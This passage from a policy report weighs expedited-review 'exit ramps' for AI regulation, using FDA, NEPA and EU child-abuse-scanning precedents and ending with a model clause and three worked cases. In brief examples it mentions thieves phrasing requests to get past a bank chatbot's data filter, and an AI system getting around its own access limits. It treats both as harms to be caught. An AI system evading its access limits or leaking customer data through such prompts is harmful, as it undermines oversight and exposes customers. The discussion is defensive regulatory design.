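The best-known cost estimate is for California's privacy rules. The state's privacy agency estimated that its 2024 draft would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, and business groups cited that figure against the rules. The agency narrowed the draft and lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion. Both figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, the largest item, so the risk assessments alone would cost far less. Supporters pointed to the agency's forecast that the rules would save more than they cost in the long run, mostly by preventing cybercrime.

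For frontier developers, critics worry more about conflicting state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Supporters can reply that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three frontier laws very similar apart from the audit. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, for example, will usually also meet California's 15-day limit. Illinois also accepts the system cards that developers already publish with new models, if they contain the required information. It lets developers comply through an equivalent federal rule if one exists. Governor JB Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald, said that Congress ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

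If the audit and paperwork cost a developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and much less for the leading ones. That cost is unlikely to stop a release. Colorado's 2024 act would have reached far more businesses, including many with no staff who knew how to test a model for bias. Oduro and colleagues, who favour assessments, acknowledge that developers still lack practical methods for much of this work. Colorado has also budgeted little to implement and enforce the 2026 law, giving its Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time job.

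## How rules can include exit ramps

An exit ramp is a provision that lets an action leave the normal procedure, or ends the procedure, under stated conditions. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois need few exit ramps because they give no official the power to refuse a release. Laws that let an official, an assessor or a judge delay a release need them far more. Legislators can choose from nine main designs, several of which work best in combination.

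### Categorical exclusions

An AI rule could borrow NEPA's categorical exclusions and apply them to security patches that leave a model's answers unchanged. The developer would confirm that a patch qualifies, record the check and install it.

Exclusions fail when they depend on something easy to measure instead of the danger. The acreage limits in the forest exclusions, for example, don't control which trees crews cut. An AI exclusion for any update under 100 lines of code would cover a one-line change that lets a model spend a customer's money. Developers could also split a large change into several small ones. Even an update that only makes a filter stricter can do harm, for example if it causes a poisons helpline to stop answering parents.

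### Acting first and documenting afterwards

Some rules let a company act first and submit the paperwork by a deadline, as FedRAMP does for encryption patches. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could switch on a repaired safeguard the same day, tell the regulator, and send full test results within 30 days. This approach suits a fault that attackers already know about.

The danger is that the fix does more harm than the original problem, or that nobody reads the results. In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests if they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and in May the FDA told manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days.

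### Changes agreed in advance

A regulator can approve a plan for future updates along with the original product, as the FDA does for some medical AI. For example, the maker of a school tutoring system might get approval to retrain it every month if each version passes a fixed test for factual errors and harmful replies. Like the FDA's plans, this one would not cover unforeseen repairs and would rely on the developer's own tests, so the regulator should repeat some of them.

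### Deadlines and silence

A deadline achieves little if nothing happens when the authority misses it, so the rule has to specify a default outcome. Choosing that default is difficult because reviewers who are short of time may check less carefully.

The best evidence on this comes from US drug approval. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency had to finish 90% of reviews within 12 months (later 10) for most drugs and six months for priority ones. If it missed that target, it risked losing the fees, but late drugs were not automatically approved. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

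Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found more safety problems after approval among drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline than among drugs it approved at other times. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted them but said that the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare reports his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, in which severe safety problems emerged with 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the other 226. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the comparison substantially.

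In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 and found that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, those still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Earlier priority drugs showed no such peak.

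The researchers then examined safety in 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had about seven times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and about three times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The researchers suggest that an approaching deadline cuts short the final stage of review, when officials and the company settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

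The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". One possible explanation for such a link is that doubtful drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline. Later, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December and before holidays, and that drugs approved in those surges had more reported side effects. This suggests that officials may rush to finish reviews even without a legal deadline.

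The bunching of approvals is much better established than the harm. Even if the harm is real, patients may not have been worse off overall, because they also got useful drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may still bring a net benefit.

If an AI rule treated silence as approval, reviewers would face more pressure than the FDA did. Suppose a regulator receives 40 applications a month and has time to read 30. The other ten systems would go into use unread if silence means approval, or be blocked without a stated reason if it means refusal. A better rule would send overdue applications to a named senior official, who would have ten days to decide and publish the reasons. Small, reversible changes could go ahead in the meantime.

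Officials can also meet a deadline by saying no. A rejection often just returns the work to the company, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, and it carries less risk to the agency's reputation than a bad approval. A legislature that sets deadlines should therefore track rejections as well as delays.

### Emergency authorisation

During a serious threat, an authority can allow temporary use of an AI system on weaker evidence than it would normally accept. If criminals were attacking hospital networks, for example, a regulator could let hospitals run an unassessed intrusion detector for 60 days.

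Officials make these decisions when evidence is scarce and the pressure to act is strong. In March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, then withdrew the authorisation in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The mistake lasted only 11 weeks because the permission was easy to revoke. An emergency permission that renews automatically would lack this protection. Emergency orders that restrict a system, like those Rasser's proposed agency could issue, need an end date just as much.

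### Waivers

A waiver excuses one system from a requirement that otherwise applies to it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allowed waivers in two memos on federal agencies' own use of AI, M-24-10, issued under President Biden in March 2024, and its replacement, M-25-21, issued under President Trump in April 2025. Both memos require agencies to take certain precautions, including an impact assessment, before using AI in ways that could seriously affect people, but let an agency's chief AI officer waive a precaution for a particular system.

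The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, why the precaution would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The 2025 memo also lets agencies run small, temporary pilots without all the precautions if the officer certifies and tracks the pilots.

The number of waivers across the government is uncertain. Agencies record them system by system, and in 2024 they could also ask OMB for up to a year's extra time. In December 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported that it was using 29 systems that affected safety or rights, and that 24 met the requirements and five had extensions. At that department, at least, extensions seem to have mattered more than waivers.

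The memos let an officer waive a procedure that would itself cause harm, which directly addresses the problem of this report. The ground for waiving procedures that obstruct critical work is much looser, since almost any delay obstructs something. The chief AI officers who decide on waivers also have a conflict of interest, because they are responsible for both promoting AI in their agencies and controlling its risks. In a rule for private companies, a regulator should grant the waivers, publish each one with its reasons and let them expire after a year.

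### Early access for defenders

A developer can give a powerful tool to people who defend computer systems before releasing it to everyone. Under an AI rule, the authority would keep a list of vetted defenders who could use a tool while its review continued. The authority would have to draw up the list before any crisis.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for models that AI companies use internally. Companies and researchers would report dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, which would pass each report to a standing group of defenders for that type of threat. The groups would have plans ready for immediate steps, such as cutting off access to a model. AI company staff could serve in rotation but would have to step aside in some cases. Finding a danger doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and this system would address that weakness, though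 nobody has tried it.

Every extra user gives attackers another password to steal. A list can also leave out the people who most need the tool. A volunteer who maintains a free software library used by thousands of companies may have no security team and no contacts in government. Officials could favour large firms, or exclude a company they disliked. Published criteria, a right to apply and places reserved for volunteers would reduce these problems.

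### Limits on lawsuits

Legislators can limit who may sue, how long they have to sue and what a judge may order. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law President Trump signed in December 2026, did all three for NEPA cases. An AI rule could let people sue only if the system affects them and they raised the problem during the review. A judge could always order a correction, but could halt the system only if it was likely to cause serious, irreversible harm.

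Strict time limits remove the pressure to do a review well. They also work badly for harms that appear late. Someone rejected by a hiring tool in March couldn't have commented on the tool's assessment the previous autumn. A time limit should therefore start when someone could reasonably have discovered the harm.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Adding one to a procedure forces legislators to ask whether the procedure still works. An AI law could require impact assessments for five years and then drop the requirement unless a vote renewed it. The clause fails if a useful protection expires because legislators are busy or can't agree.

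The EU instead attached a sunset clause to an exemption, so a defensive system lost its legal protection when the exemption expired. Email and messaging companies scan messages for images of child sexual abuse, mostly by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known ones. On December 21, 2020, EU privacy rules for electronic communications began to cover these services, before legislators had agreed on an exemption for scanning.

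Some companies, including Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn, kept scanning, but Facebook stopped in the EU. According to NCMEC (2022), the US centre that collects companies' reports of such material, reports concerning the EU fell by 46 percent in the first three weeks and by 58 percent over 18 weeks. For 2021 as a whole, they fell from about 1.05 million to 556,000, while reports worldwide rose by 35 percent. NCMEC acknowledges that other factors may affect such figures, but given the worldwide rise, the lapse probably caused most of the fall.

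The EU passed a temporary exemption in July 2021 and later extended it to April 3, 2026, because a permanent law was still under negotiation. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, members voted 458 to 103 on March 11, 2026, for another extension with amendments. Talks with national governments then failed. On March 26, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 to 228, and the exemption lapsed.

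This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat all said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Germany's federal police had warned of a drastic fall in tips, but *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that they were still receiving more than 10,000 a month in June. The number had dropped slightly, though it often fluctuates, and the police had found no definite link with the lapse.

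Meister concludes that the exemption isn't needed. The evidence for that is weak, because it covers one country for less than three months, and the tips kept coming only because large companies accepted a legal risk. Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* that lawyers saw a growing danger of court challenges. A smaller company with fewer lawyers might have stopped scanning. The two lapses had such different results largely because of what a few companies decided.

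The exemption came back on July 31 and runs until April 3, 2028. In July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 did not, but EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) explains that rejection at that stage needed 360 votes. Members did add a ban on using the exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The privacy case against scanning is that it searches everyone's messages without any reason to suspect them. LinkedIn processed 21 million images from the EU in 2022, according to EU Monitor. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted the aim of fighting child abuse but asked for effective safeguards against general and indiscriminate scanning. Mistakes can also be very damaging, since a company may report an innocent person to the police. About half of the tips the German police receive turn out not to involve a crime.

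Supporters dispute how often the reports are wrong. Swiss police were quoted as saying that just under 10 percent of the reports they received were criminally relevant. NCMEC checked the 2020 reports it had sent them and estimated that at least 63 percent of those based on images contained graphic abuse. *EU Failure on Child Safety*, by the IWF, a British charity that works to remove such images, argues that scanning is targeted because nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. This argument is more convincing for software that matches known images than for AI that tries to recognise new images or an adult grooming a child. In July, 345 members voted to forbid scanning for unknown images and 346 to forbid scanning for grooming, both just short of the 360 needed.

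The restored law also contains an exit ramp. A company must normally assess a scanning tool's effect on privacy and consult a regulator before using it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) gives a company that was already using a tool eight months' grace from both requirements if it starts the consultation within a month. A company with a new tool gets no grace, even if it intrudes less on privacy, so Huber's complaint about old and new hazards applies here too.

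An AI law with a temporary fast path should avoid ending it abruptly. The law could require a vote six months before the expiry date and let systems already on the fast path continue for six months after that date, with no new ones joining.

### Safer than what

Developers could use any of these exit ramps to avoid review, because every developer can call its product safer. A developer can compare a new chatbot with its worst old one, or with no chatbot at all. It can also judge safety by the harm on which its product does best. A system that gives fewer dangerous medical answers may also be better at persuading people to buy things they can't afford, and averaging the two would hide the second effect.

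People may also disagree about what counts as harm. A scanner that finds more abuse images by reading more private messages is safer for some people and more intrusive for everyone else. A test can measure both effects, but legislators have to decide how to weigh them when they write the rule, by listing the harms that count and the largest increase they will accept in each.

Defensive tools raise a further problem, because many of them can also be used to attack. Suppose a tool can find a serious flaw in each of 500 widely used programs. If the maintainers get it a month before anyone else, fix 400 of the programs and persuade users to install the fixes, attackers who get the tool later can exploit the other 100. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can start on all 500. The tool is the same in both cases, so an authority can't judge it without knowing who will use it and how quickly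 they can act.

### Entry conditions

A fast path therefore needs conditions that an outsider can check. These six would exclude most weak claims:

- A named comparator: the developer identifies the system that the same users would otherwise keep using.
- Evidence of lower harm: it chooses the tests and pass marks before seeing the results, and an outsider can repeat them.
- Limited scope: the change gives the system no new users, uses, data sources or powers.
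- Reversibility: the developer can withdraw the change quickly and has something safe to use instead.
- Logging: it records which version ran when, and what went wrong.
- Automatic return to full review: the permission ends if a condition stops being true, without an official having to act.

The condition on powers would have caught Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which let the system move the stabiliser much further. The reversibility condition rules out releasing a model for download, since nobody can recall the copies. That would exclude some real improvements, including free security tools, but a mistake in them would be permanent.

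For the automatic return, Mehta suggests setting the normal level of control from measurements over recent weeks or months, and tightening it immediately if a single test result exceeds a threshold declared in advance. Similarly, a developer on the fast path could report failures every month but lose its permission at once if the system did something on a short list, such as getting around its own access limits.

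Small increases in harm can also add up. If each update may raise the rate of some other harm by one percentage point over the previous version, ten updates can raise it by ten points. The rule should therefore compare every update with the last version that passed a full review.

### A model clause

A legislature could put these conditions into a short clause:

1. A developer may put a change into use before full review if it notifies the authority the same day and shows that:
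   - (a) the change replaces a named system or safeguard that the same users would otherwise keep using;
   - (b) in repeatable tests with pass marks fixed in advance, the change reduces a named harm and makes no other listed harm worse by more than one percentage point, compared with the last version that passed full review;
   - (c) the change adds no users, uses, data sources or powers to act;
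   - (d) the developer can withdraw the change within 24 hours and has a safe fallback;
   - (e) the developer logs versions, failures and withdrawals, and opens the logs to the authority.
2. A tool that finds security flaws may go beyond (c) if it stays on the developer's computers and only defenders on the authority's published list can use it. They may test only systems they have permission to test, and must report each flaw to the software's maintainer within seven days.
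3. The permission ends if the developer does not apply for full review within 30 days, or if any condition stops being true. The developer must then switch to the fallback.
4. The authority may suspend the permission at any time by giving written reasons. It must decide the full application within 180 days. If it does not, the change may stay in use within its existing scope, and the head of the authority must publish an explanation.

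The fallback in (d) can be to switch off the protected feature instead of restoring the old safeguard. This may be safer if attackers know how to defeat that safeguard.

The numbers in the clause are starting points. One percentage point is a sensible limit for harmless questions that a filter wrongly blocks, but far too high for fatal drug doses. A real rule would set a separate limit for each harm.

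### Three cases

The clause gives different results for three invented products:

| Condition | Repaired bank filter | Flaw-finding tool | New general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named comparator | The old filter | The defenders' current scanner | None that fits all its uses |
| Lower harm | Yes | Yes, in a trial | Only on some tests |
| Limited scope | Yes | Only under paragraph 2 | No |
| Reversible | Yes | Access, but not what users have learned | Yes, while the maker hosts it |
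| Logging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Immediate use | Vetted defenders only | Full review first |

A bank's chatbot has a filter that stops it from revealing other customers' details, and thieves have found a phrasing that gets past it. The developer repairs the filter in two days. The new filter stops 392 of 400 attempts to extract data, compared with 300 for the old one. It wrongly blocks 115 of 5,000 ordinary questions, up from 100, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. The new filter qualifies, and the bank can use it that afternoon. If it later fails, the bank can stop the chatbot from looking up accounts at all. If the developer had also let the filter freeze accounts that looked suspicious, the change would have given it a new power and failed condition (c). The developer could still release the repair without that power.

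The flaw-finding tool is a harder case. In a two-month trial, 20 security teams using their usual scanner find and fix 30 serious flaws. Another 20 similar teams use the new tool, find 240 and fix 90. The tool reduces the named harm, which is the number of serious flaws left open. But it also produces a list of 150 known, unfixed flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief. The developer can cut off a user's access within minutes, but the user will still know about the flaws they have already found.

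Paragraph 2 lets vetted teams have the tool on these terms because the flaws already exist and attackers may find them by other means. The authority should judge the tool by how many flaws the teams fix, since finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws. It could also require the developer to slow the search when a team falls behind. A public release would fail condition (c) and have to wait for full review.

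The third product is a new general-purpose model that its maker calls the safest it has built. On a public test, it gives 40 percent fewer harmful answers than its predecessor. Unlike its predecessor, it can also work unattended for a whole day and control a web browser. Those new abilities alone make it fail condition (c). The maker can't satisfy condition (b) either, because the test covers harmful answers and the new risks come from what the model does by itself. There is also no single comparator, since without the new model some customers would use the old one, others a rival's, and others no AI at all.

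The new model may well be safer, in which case full review would delay a real improvement. If most of the drop in harmful answers comes from a better filter, the maker can add that filter to the old model under paragraph 1 and get part of the benefit during the review. If the improvement comes from the new model's training, the maker has nothing to transfer, and users of the old model will have to wait.
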